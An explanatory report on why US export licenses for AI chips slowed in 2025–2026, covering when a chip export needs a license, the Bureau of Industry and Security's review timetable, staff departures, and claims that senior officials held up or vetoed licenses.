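# Delays in US chip export licensing and staffing at the Bureau of Industry and Security

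## When a chip export needs a license and how applications are reviewed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Bloomberg reported on April 10, 2026, that licenses for chips bound for allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, about double the 38 days of fiscal 2023, and that the bureau had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing and rulemaking staff (*Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck*, reprinted in full by Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*). Chip companies complained that billions of dollars in exports were being held up, while an unnamed person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control from the top had caused a backlog.

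Two parts of the bureau do most of its export work. Export Administration reviews license applications and writes the rules, and Export Enforcement's agents investigate violations. The bureau also checks foreign buyers, sometimes before it grants a license and sometimes after the goods have arrived. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS processed 37,943 applications in 2023. That total covers firearms and satellite parts as well as chips.

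### What decides whether an exporter must apply

Most US exports do not need a license. Under the Export Administration Regulations, whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

Whether a chip export needs a license depends first on the item being exported. Controlled goods carry an Export Control Classification Number. The most relevant here are 3A090, for AI chips (advanced processors, such as Nvidia's H200, used to train or run AI models), and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Most chips are not AI chips and fall under neither. An exporter who is unsure may ask the bureau to classify the product, and BIS's *Part 750*, its rules for processing applications, allows 14 calendar days for the answer.

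The export rules sort destinations into country groups, and a country can belong to more than one. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise missile concerns.

The end user can matter more than the country. A company on the Entity List, the bureau's list of foreign parties to which it restricts exports on national security or foreign policy grounds, may need a license for goods that other companies in the same country can buy without one. For now, these restrictions apply only to the parties named on the list. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended them to any firm at least 50% owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule within two months, during trade talks with China, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export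 Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. The last of the four facts is end use, since some uses, including missiles, can trigger a license requirement of their own.

The regulations also cover reexports from one foreign country to another, transfers within a single foreign country, and AI chips that foreign factories make with American technology. If a chip designer in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a foreign national without permanent residence, the regulations treat this as an export to the engineer's home country. The company may need a license for this "deemed export" even though nothing was shipped. When BIS licenses the release of technology to a foreign company, the license also covers the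 company's permanent and regular employees of other nationalities at the licensed sites, unless a license condition excludes them.

### Three shipments

Exporters currently don't need a license to ship an AI chip to an ordinary Canadian or Japanese company. The current list of restricted destinations dates from November 19, 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It covers Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). BIS added those five countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere, and it exempts buyers with a US parent company if the exporter files reports. A shipment to Canada or Japan can still need a license because of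 the buyer or the use, for instance if it goes to an Entity List company in Toronto or, under the same new rule, to an Osaka data center that rents out large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms.

The person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg, in the account that Transport Topics carried, that chips for allied countries need a license only if the item could go into missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. That is nearly right for AI chips, so an ordinary sale of Nvidia processors to an ordinary Japanese firm should not need a license. The slow licenses for allies described in the April article presumably involved something else, such as a restricted buyer, a missile-capable part or a release of controlled technology.

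An exporter does need a license to send the same chip to a Chinese-owned company in Japan. The law firm Baker McKenzie traces this requirement to November 17, 2023. It applies to any company that has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent does, wherever the company itself is located. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) keeps a presumption of denial for these buyers, which means that reviewers will deny an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Lawyers have asked since 2023 whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent", and according to Baker McKenzie the bureau's latest guidance does not settle the question.

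An AI chip shipped to China needs a license unless a license exception applies. Since January 15, 2026, how BIS reviews the application has depended on the chip's total processing performance and memory bandwidth. Total processing performance is the chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of its memory. A chip with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X, can get case-by-case review. An application for a chip that reaches either limit faces a presumption of denial.

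Case-by-case review has several conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders for American customers, that making the chips for China will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of its US shipments. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorized remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before they ship. An H200 sent to China from a third country, rather than from the United States, faces a presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to add only about 100 applications a year to the existing 38,000, but each one includes several certifications to check.

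### The AI Diffusion Rule

For 22 months the regulations on paper required far more than this. On January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which imposed a license requirement on AI chips for every country in the world and added controls on the weights of some advanced AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training). Miller & Chevalier summarize the rule's three tiers as an exemption for the first, a presumption of approval for the second and a presumption of denial for the third, which included China. Canada and Japan were in the first tier, so even in full force the rule would have let most sales of AI chips to Canadian and Japanese companies go ahead without an application. The burden would have fallen on the second tier, a large group of countries, many of which had faced no license requirement before.

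The rule never took full effect. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind and replace it. In practice, exporters selling to most of the world went back to the rules of 2023 and 2024. The rule's text, however, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

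That gap between text and practice made it unclear whether the second of the three shipments needed a license. When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it moved the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, as it applied to the strongest chips, from its old section into the new worldwide requirement. Baker McKenzie describes the resulting uncertainty about whether BIS was still enforcing the older requirement if it was not enforcing the worldwide one. BIS took more than a year to answer, in guidance dated May 31, 2026. The guidance told exporters to keep seeking licenses for these buyers and said that data center operators acting in good faith could keep using the chips they had until further notice (BIS, 2026). The allowance for operators suggests that some chips had already reached such buyers without a license. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), a secondhand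 account of Bloomberg's reporting, says officials disagreed about whether a loophole had existed.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 to review the press release. On May 12, 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), GAO concluded that BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress and the head of GAO that the non-enforcement policy required. In Baker McKenzie's reading, exporters could carry on as before. Still, anyone planning a shipment between May 2025 and November 2026 had to work out which parts of the published regulations BIS intended to enforce.

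### From registration to decision

The regulations set a timetable for reviewing license applications. The timetable starts at registration, when the application enters BIS's electronic system. BIS undertakes to register complete applications promptly, but any days between submission and registration do not count. If BIS returns an application without action because of a defect it could not fix, and the company files again, the count starts over.

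BIS then has nine days for its first review. A licensing officer, the career employee who handles the application, checks the classification and asks for anything missing. In that time, BIS can return the application because no license is needed, approve it, give notice that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments.

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, though each can tell BIS that it does not need to see certain types. Energy is concerned mainly with nuclear uses. AI chips fall under the "regional stability" control, which Defense and State handle. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and a recommendation to deny must cite a legal basis. If a department misses the deadline, the regulations treat it as having no objection.

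An application goes to the Operating Committee only if the departments disagree about it. The committee's chair hears from the departments and then decides alone. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes. An official whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the appeal. Further appeals go to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs, and then to the President.

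| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review by BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Vote of the Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

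The steps add up to 90 days, which is also the overall limit for the government to resolve an application or refer it to the President. This allows time for a dispute to reach the President, but an application on which the departments agree should clear them by day 39. The timetable applies to applications registered since February 1996, long before AI chips were a concern.

In practice, the process is looser than the table suggests. BIS's web page *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the 14 days for the chair's decision as an average, but the regulation sets them as a limit. GAO found that some of the bureau's background reports on foreign buyers are on a classified site that few people at Defense and Energy can open. Reviewers told GAO that they have at times recommended denial simply to start the dispute process, because more information comes out there. An application can therefore spend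 extra weeks in dispute even though nobody had a settled objection to it.

A denial takes longer still. Within five days of deciding that it intends to deny an application, BIS must send the applicant a letter that gives its reasons and lists any changes that might lead to approval. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the letter, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

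### When the clock stops, and what 90 days means

An application can be pending for well over 90 days and still be on time, because some waiting does not count toward the limit. BIS stops the clock when the applicant agrees to a delay, which includes time spent answering questions or negotiating conditions, and when the applicant has yet to supply information that another department requested. It also stops the clock for a pre-license check, in which officials verify that the foreign buyer is real and reliable, provided that the government orders the check and reports the results promptly. Other reasons for stopping the clock are requests for assurances from a foreign government, consultations that international agreements require, and certain notices to Congress.

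The list does not include staff shortages or policy holds, in which an application waits because senior officials have not settled the policy that applies to it. The clock keeps running in either case. A department that misses its deadline loses its say in the decision, but the timetable sets no such penalty for BIS, so an applicant still waiting on day 91 has neither a license nor a refusal to appeal.

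Congress has also named a shorter period of 30 days. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the bureau's licensing powers, it said that the Secretary of Commerce should make best efforts to see that processing is "generally accomplished within 30 days from the date of such license request". The U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced five days after the Bloomberg article, quotes this passage next to the 90-day limit. The passage is a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion, and the word "generally" allows for exceptions. The 30 days run from the date of the request instead of from registration. The 90-day limit comes from a 1995 executive order and the regulations, and it covers every application.

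Congress's aim and the 90-day limit are not very consistent with each other. An application that goes to other departments can take 39 days even when there is no dispute and nobody is late, which is over a week longer than Congress's aim. An average of 76 days exceeds that aim by far more but is still under the 90-day limit, although that average could include many applications that ran well past day 90.

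## The view that the bureau has too few licensing staff

One explanation for the long waits is that BIS doesn't have enough people to review the applications. Jacob Feldgoise, a data analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Bloomberg in an article reprinted by Transport Topics that staffing cuts leave the bureau less able to write and revise its rules, to anticipate the unintended effects of new controls, and "to process licenses in a timely manner". Gregory Allen, who studies export controls at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called it "penny-wise and pound-foolish to not invest in this office". The shortage they describe began well before the 2025 departures.

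### More applications for the same number of positions

Export Administration had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. The number of applications BIS processed annually rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. Applications per position therefore rose by just over half, from about 114 to about 174. BIS attributes its heavier workload to the controls on Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, closer scrutiny of exports to China, and the firearms exports it took over from the State Department in 2020.

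The rest of the bureau did grow. Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but 104 of the 182 new ones went to the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services. That office deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars, and has no part in export licensing. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247.

The figure of 174 is only a rough guide to anyone's actual workload. Export Administration's staff also write rules, review foreign investments and handle treaty inspections, so an officer who works only on licenses must see many more applications than that. Funded positions also include empty ones. Export Administration had 14 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2024, and without them the load comes to about 186 per employee. On the other hand, some of the unit's other work shrank over the same decade, as GAO's data show:

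| Work of Export Administration | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 |
| Determinations of whether a transaction needed a license | 2,222 | 3,411 |
| Requests to classify a product | 5,577 | 3,700 |
| Reviews of which agency controls a product | 1,203 | 191 |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 |

The total of the first four rows rose by about a third, much less than the 53% rise in applications alone. But this total counts every request equally, and some clearly take more work than others. An application to send H200s to China comes with many certifications to check, while one to send rifle scopes to a regular customer may need very little work.

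GAO mainly criticized this gap in the data. BIS counts the tasks it completes, but the counts don't include how long each task takes or how many people it requires. Its last bureau-wide workforce plan, made in 2016, was supposed to guide budgets from fiscal 2018 through 2022, but GAO found no mention of it in those years' budget requests. BIS officials couldn't confirm whether anyone had used the plan after fiscal 2017, because the employees who worked on it had left. In a newer document from March 2024, the Commerce Department identified a need for more enforcement and technical experts. GAO asked for the analysis behind it, but the material it received did not include the model used to produce the estimates.

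BIS told GAO that it plans its staffing a year at a time, partly because its funding is too volatile to forecast further ahead. As a result, the bureau has no worked-out estimate of how many licensing officers it needs, and GAO didn't produce one either. GAO's finding supports a weaker claim than Feldgoise's or Allen's: the work grew but the number of positions didn't, and nobody has shown how many are needed. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation to make a long-term workforce plan, but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further. The recommendation is still open.

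BIS has also had trouble keeping existing positions filled. In 2022 Congress gave it emergency money for work related to Ukraine, and BIS used some of the money to hire temporary staff. Over the next two fiscal years it moved 30 of them into permanent Export Administration positions that had been vacant, which is nearly one position in seven.

The long shortage alone can't explain the recent waits, since BIS averaged 38 days per application in fiscal 2023 with about as many positions as it had a decade earlier. But it probably left the bureau with little spare capacity when staff began departing.

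### Who has left since 2025

The departures began within weeks of President Trump's return to office. In early March, Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) named three senior career officials who had left or were about to: Matt Borman, the bureau's longtime expert on dual-use regulations, and two former office directors, Eileen Albanese and Karen NiesVogel. NiesVogel had been planning to retire for some time, but the newsletter article *Mixed Messaging BIS* (2025) reports that most of the senior leadership was forced to take "early retirement" in the administration's first two months. By June the bureau had lost senior engineers, division directors and leading experts on the regulations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025).

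An April 2026 Bloomberg article, carried by Transport Topics, gives several figures on this that are easy to confuse because they come from different sources and measure different things.

Headcount across the whole bureau fell by 101 employees, or 19%, from 2024, according to official figures from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. This is a net change, so more than 101 people may have left if BIS also hired in the meantime. The drop is consistent with GAO's count of 585 positions and 52 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2024, which means BIS had 533 employees. Losing 101 of them is a 19% cut and would leave about 430.

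Bloomberg made its own count for Export Administration, using employees' LinkedIn profiles, the bureau's website and interviews with people who knew about the changes. It concluded that nearly a fifth of the unit's 218 employees, or around 40 people, had left. The count doesn't subtract new hires, so the unit may have shrunk by less. It could also miss people who never updated a profile. The 218 comes from a March 2024 budget request, which counted positions, some of them presumably vacant. Some of the departures may have come before Trump took office, and some people would have retired under any president. Bloomberg gives no normal turnover rate for comparison.

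The two percentages are nearly the same, but the bureau-wide one is a poor measure of staff losses in licensing because it includes other offices. The Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, for example, doesn't review export licenses, and one person told Bloomberg that about half of its roughly 85 people had left. That is about 42 people, as many as Export Administration lost.

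Some of Bloomberg's sources said that at least 15 licensing officers had left BIS. Of the staffing figures, this one bears most directly on waiting times, but it is also the least documented. The article doesn't give the original number of licensing officers, so readers can't tell whether BIS lost a tenth of them or a third.

Ten of Export Administration's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, and some had been held by three people. Bloomberg counted at least 13 departures among division directors, office directors and assistant secretaries, including the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Nine of the 13 had worked at BIS for ten years or more. Some of the remaining senior staff were doing two jobs.

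Export Administration has had no permanent head for much of this period. By April 2026, the nomination of Landon Heid had fallen through, and Steven Haines was acting head but was already set to take another post elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The bureau's undated web page *BIS leadership and offices* lists Noah Jaffe as acting head instead. Bloomberg's sources also said that the International Policy Office, which worked on country-specific policy and export controls with allies, had no staff, though the office appears on an undated bureau staff page.

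Federal employment fell nearly everywhere in this period, so some loss of staff at BIS was to be expected. In a separate review of 22 large agencies, GAO found that their combined workforce shrank by just over 11% between December 2024 and January 2026. BIS's 19% loss was well above that, though the Department of Education lost more than 45%.

The 19% may be out of date. BIS told Bloomberg, through the unnamed person familiar with its operations, that it aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026, but no headcount that would show whether it succeeded seems to have been published since then. OPM's *Workforce Changes*, which has data through September 2026, shows 258,108 fewer federal employees than on January 20, 2025, but that total doesn't separate out BIS. In a July 29 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked BIS to say by August 12 how many employees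 had left since Trump's inauguration, how many it had replaced, and whether reduced staffing had caused the longer waits. The loss of "roughly 20%" mentioned in her letter is for the whole Commerce Department, not BIS alone.

### How losing experts slows a review

Two former senior officials told Export Compliance Daily in early 2025 that BIS staff were not interchangeable, because the bureau was already "one employee deep" in many areas of technology. Forty departures from a unit of about 200 may therefore matter more than they would if colleagues could cover the work.

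A licensing officer has to understand the product well enough to check its classification and to judge what the buyer could do with it. If the one engineer who knows a certain kind of chipmaking tool leaves, the next application for such a tool goes to someone who has to learn the subject first or send the exporter questions that the engineer wouldn't have needed to ask. Either way the exporter waits longer, and the time spent answering questions may not count toward the 90-day limit.

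William Reinsch, who once ran BIS, told Export Compliance Daily that in licensing "everything is in the weeds" and that losing the people who knew the items would lead to a lot of mistakes. Reid Whitten, a trade lawyer, said a replacement might be an expert in some field but, without hands-on experience of the regulations, would still need time to learn the work. If he's right, reviews would return to their earlier speed well after hiring had restored the headcount.

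Rulemaking has the same problem. Borman had led the writing of the Russia controls, and Reinsch called him "really indispensable". Meghan Harris, who worked at BIS and on the National Security Council in Trump's first term, said that people who can write such technical rules are "not easily replaced" and that losing them would slow things down. When a rule is unclear, exporters have to ask BIS what it means or apply for a license to be safe, and both add work for the remaining staff. The confusion over Chinese-owned companies abroad, which BIS took more than a year to clear up, may be an example, but officials reportedly also disagreed about the substance, so it's hard to blame that delay on staffing alone.

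Most of these comments are predictions made in the first weeks of the departures, and several come from people with reasons to dislike what was happening. Thea Kendler, who called the losses a "tremendous blow", had run Export Administration under Biden until that January. Harris is more persuasive because she served under Trump. Later accounts are consistent with these comments but offer no measurements. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes an "exodus of longtime BIS officials" and advises exporters to allow longer lead times. Miller & Chevalier link the slower average processing to "significant personnel turnover", along with the government shutdown and other factors.

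In CSIS's *Management Matters* (2026), Reinsch raised a different problem. The bureau's experts don't work in factories or laboratories, so they learn about new products from the companies that make them. According to Reinsch, the current leadership has told staff not to maintain contact with private industry. If so, even the engineers who stayed will gradually fall behind on the technology they review, and a headcount wouldn't show this. Reinsch only partly supports the staffing explanation, however, since he attributes the backlog itself to the under secretary's review of every application.

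### Tariff investigations in the same unit

Export Administration also investigates imports. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security, after the Commerce Department has studied their effects. Export Administration does those studies, and Trump has made them central to trade policy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists eight subjects of investigation in fiscal 2025: cars, copper, critical minerals, heavy trucks, timber and lumber, pharmaceuticals, semiconductors and the equipment to make them, and commercial aircraft. The bureau described this as far more than ever before. By July 2026 the count had passed a dozen, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), the prepared testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the bureau. The work also continues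 after an investigation ends, because Export Administration helps administer the steel and aluminum tariffs, including a process for extending them to more products made from those metals.

All this could plausibly take people away from licensing, but there is little evidence that it does. BIS has a separate group for the tariff program, and none of Bloomberg's sources describes a licensing officer being moved to it. But the two kinds of work share senior managers, and two of the directors who left had overseen tariff analysis. A study of semiconductor imports presumably also needs advice from the same chip experts who are needed for chip licenses. So the two probably compete for staff time to some extent, but outsiders can't tell how much.

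The demand that enforcement places on the unit's engineers is better documented. When investigators pursue a suspected illegal export, someone has to determine whether the item needed a license, and sometimes has to testify about it in court. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the same budget document that 33 of Export Administration's technical staff were making these determinations for about 150 criminal investigators. That is equal to 15% of the unit's 218 positions. BIS wanted far more investigators and calculated that it would need at least 19 more technical staff to keep the ratio about the same. BIS therefore has a rule of thumb for how many engineers its investigators need, but GAO could not find one for the staff who review applications. The 38 additional positions that Kessler requested for Export Administration in 2026 are also meant to support enforcement.

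### The reply from inside the bureau

The person familiar with the bureau's operations didn't dispute the departures when Bloomberg asked about them. The person said many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they did their jobs after Trump took office, according to the account in Transport Topics.

That may well be true of some of them. The new leadership might reasonably want to replace an officer who kept approving applications it wanted to examine more closely. But the bureau loses a chip engineer's knowledge whether or not the engineer was disgruntled. The description also seems a poor fit for the nine senior officials with ten or more years at BIS, who had already worked through Trump's first term. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, blames the leadership, which she told Bloomberg had shown "baseless distrust" of career staff. Neither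 she nor the person familiar with the bureau offered evidence of how many people left for each reason.

A stronger answer for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is that it could need fewer staff if it required fewer licenses. BIS told Congress in 2025 that it planned a "leaner organization" within Export Administration. It would drop unnecessary license requirements and put its people on the riskiest transactions, although the same document predicted that the unit's workload would grow considerably. The person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that applications fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025. If that is right and BIS replaced none of the people who left, each remaining employee in Export Administration would have had only about 5% more applications than before.

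## The view that senior officials hold licenses up

Exporters, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove and several current and former employees put more of the blame on the bureau's leaders. They say a licensing officer can finish reviewing an application promptly and the exporter still gets no answer, because someone higher up has ordered a halt, wants to see the file or hasn't decided the policy. Kamlager-Dove told Bloomberg that much of the dysfunction seemed to come from the leadership's "marginalization of career staff". If she is right, hiring more licensing officers would mostly increase the number of finished applications waiting for senior officials.

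Much of the evidence comes from people who would not give their names. The suspension of early 2025 is better documented than the rest.

### The suspension of early 2025

Around February 5, 2025, about two weeks after Trump's inauguration, BIS stopped work on many newly filed license applications without announcing it. Licensing officers confirmed an instruction to "hold without action" all new applications filed after that date, according to the law firm Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications*. A freight forwarder got the same confirmation from BIS on February 14 (Green Worldwide Shipping's *BIS Pauses New Export License Applications* (2025)). In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025), trade lawyer Doug Jacobson said the head of the bureau's Munitions Control Division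 had confirmed the freeze to one of his clients.

Exporters can see the status "Hold Without Action" in STELA, the online portal that tracks applications. BIS had used it in 2023, when it paused licenses for many firearm exports. Companies could still apply during that pause, but BIS did not process their applications until it ended, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Halts New Licenses for Firearm Exports* (2023). The 2025 freeze was far broader than the firearms pause, which covered one kind of product and exempted government buyers, and it came with no explanation. Neither Jacobson nor Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, knew of an earlier freeze like it.

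The freeze seems to have started with James Rockas, who was acting under secretary for most of February. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chipmakers' trade group, gave its members a milder account. Its sources said there was no "formal hold". They said Rockas had asked to review licenses to make sure they fitted the new administration's policy, and officers mindful of the legal deadlines had put some applications on hold while things settled down. So it's unclear whether Rockas ordered the freeze that kept exporters waiting or whether it resulted from his review.

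A former senior official gave the most serious account of that review in letters to members of the Senate Banking Committee. The official wrote that staff were printing out some applications for Rockas to decide personally, after other departments had reviewed them and agreed on the outcome. Export Compliance Daily saw one letter but did not name the writer, who called the practice a direct violation of the Export Control Reform Act. That is debatable, since the act gives licensing duties to the Secretary of Commerce, who can presumably let a political appointee make decisions. The secrecy is harder to defend, because the act requires decisions "in an expeditious manner, with transparency to applicants on the status" of their applications, as Representative Gregory Meeks (2026) points out in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a House licensing proposal.

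BIS resumed processing some applications in late February, around the time Robert Burkett replaced Rockas. Export Compliance Daily checked STELA and found that some held applications had moved to other departments and BIS had approved one by February 25. Lawyers thought the bureau was still holding more sensitive applications, such as those to export advanced technology to China.

Bloomberg's April 2026 article, as carried by Transport Topics, says the suspension covered all license processing, lasted months and was in effect in March 2025. The article relies on one unnamed person and on photos of a licensing officer's operating procedures. By June, BIS had lifted and reimposed the pause several times, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times*, so the suspension was probably intermittent during those months.

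Tim Mooney, the acting director of the bureau's Regulatory Policy Division, answered the complaints on the record at an advisory committee meeting that June. He said licenses were moving and some were taking "a little bit longer". One committee member replied that they hadn't seen a license come out since January. Katherine Moy, a trade lawyer at Microsoft, said the process had "basically ground to a halt" over the previous six months. They could all be right if BIS was issuing licenses for some goods while companies with more sensitive products received none.

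### The summer backlog and Nvidia's H20

Complaints grew over the summer. On August 1, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that thousands of applications were stalled. Marine Link republished the article as *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025). One unnamed US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades.

The article gives no figures for earlier years, so the official's claim is hard to check. In fiscal 2023, BIS handled about 104 applications per calendar day and took 38 days on average, so around 4,000 would have been pending at any time. "Thousands" of pending applications is therefore less alarming than it sounds. If the sources are right, the summer of 2025 was unusual because many applications had stopped moving.

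Sean Stein, president of the US-China Business Council, said licenses were not moving in whole sectors, including chipmaking equipment worth billions of dollars. Jim Anzalone, a trade consultant in Florida, reported delays for sensors, radars and sonar going to Latin America, so the problem extended beyond China. Ron Kirk, a former US trade representative who now practices law, complained that the delays conflicted with Trump's aim of boosting exports (Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Licensing Has 'Almost Become Stagnant,' Former Official Says* (2025)). Reuters' sources, however, stressed that BIS was still approving some licenses, especially for allied countries.

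The best-known case was the H20, an AI chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On July 14, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted, and Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick and other officials confirmed they would allow the sales. More than two weeks later, BIS had issued none, and billions of dollars in orders were waiting. Oelofse (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* that the licenses began to arrive after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove later introduced a bill to stop the administration from charging for licenses (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Kamlager-Dove, Krishnamoorthi Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump’s Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme*, 2025).

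The H20 is the strongest single example of a delay caused by senior officials. The technical questions about the chip were the same in August as in July, but by August there was a revenue agreement with the government. The timing doesn't prove that officials were holding the licenses back for the money, but it would be quite a coincidence if a shortage of engineers had eased in the same two weeks. The case is weak evidence about ordinary applications, which almost never involve such an agreement.

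The Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters for the August 1 article. Wccftech's *Nvidia H20 AI Export License Approval Reportedly Faces a Backlog* reports secondhand that the department attributed the backlog to "strictly checking" applications instead of "rubber-stamping" them. If that paraphrase is accurate, the department acknowledged in 2025 that closer review had caused a backlog, which is hard to reconcile with the denial that Bloomberg reported in April 2026.

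### Kessler's review of individual licenses

Jeffrey Kessler became under secretary in March 2025. Some staff complained to Reuters that he micromanaged the bureau. Unnamed sources in the article, carried by Marine Link, said that soon after he arrived he urged staff to limit their communications with companies, and that he later asked them to log all meetings in a spreadsheet. They also said it was tricky to get his office's approval for meetings with other government agencies. If those included the meetings where departments settle license disputes, disputed applications would have been left unresolved. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about these meetings in a July 2026 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, requesting an explanation if the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy were not meeting regularly.

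Several people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that since 2025 Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. According to the article in Transport Topics, he now has an IT system that speeds up these checks and lets him block any license. The bureau handles more than a hundred licenses a day, many of them routine. Several of the people said his predecessors rarely got involved in individual applications.

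William Reinsch, who once ran the bureau, goes further in his CSIS column. He writes that the leadership has decreed that the under secretary must review every application, and that the result is a growing backlog. He no longer works in government and gives no source for the decree. Warren's letter also cites press reports that Kessler stalls applications while he reads large numbers of documents, but because the letter relies on those reports, it isn't independent confirmation.

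If Kessler only has the power to block a license, most applications could go through with little delay, and only those he picked out would wait. If BIS can't issue a license until he has looked at it, every application has to wait for him. At three minutes each, a hundred applications a day would take him five hours, on top of running the bureau, and applications would pile up whenever he traveled or had a crisis to handle. Nobody has published the procedure, but Bloomberg's wording better fits a power to block, while Reinsch's better fits a required review.

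Either version departs from the role that the regulations describe. They make the under secretary responsible for deciding companies' appeals of license denials and define no other role for the under secretary in license applications. The appeals process is designed for cases where someone else made the original decision. If Kessler blocks a license himself and BIS then denies it, the company has to appeal to him.

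Signs of this shift appeared before Kessler arrived. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the new administration, proposed that the under secretary replace the assistant secretary for export administration as the lead in resolving license disputes between departments. Export Compliance Daily reported that Rockas and Burkett were credited with contributing to the plan's recommendations for the Commerce Department. Trump has disavowed the plan, and no evidence shows that Kessler was following it.

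People familiar with Kessler's remarks said he insisted at an all-staff meeting in February 2026 that there was no pause in licensing and that the agency's statistics showed no change in the number of licenses issued. They said some attendees groaned. The person familiar with the bureau's operations called this account of the meeting false. That person conceded that the administration had exercised more control over the agency's work but denied that this had caused a backlog. Bloomberg's article includes no specific denial of the veto or the IT system, and the department's spokespeople declined to comment.

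Close control by senior officials doesn't always slow licensing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Under Secretary Kessler had pressed staff in the preceding months to speed up approvals of Nvidia's H200 chips for China. This complicates the view that he simply holds up applications, but it supports the broader claim that the speed of a license depends on what senior officials want, at least for the chips they care most about.

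### Lutnick's reported demand for the final word

The control reportedly extends one level higher, to Lutnick. According to the article in Transport Topics, several people told Bloomberg that he frequently insists on making the final decision himself, and that this has delayed chip licenses and even trips by the department's staff. The person familiar with the bureau's operations said this was false. Neither side offered a document, and the article names no license that Lutnick held up. For now, the evidence consists of anonymous statements from several people who made the accusation and one who denied it.

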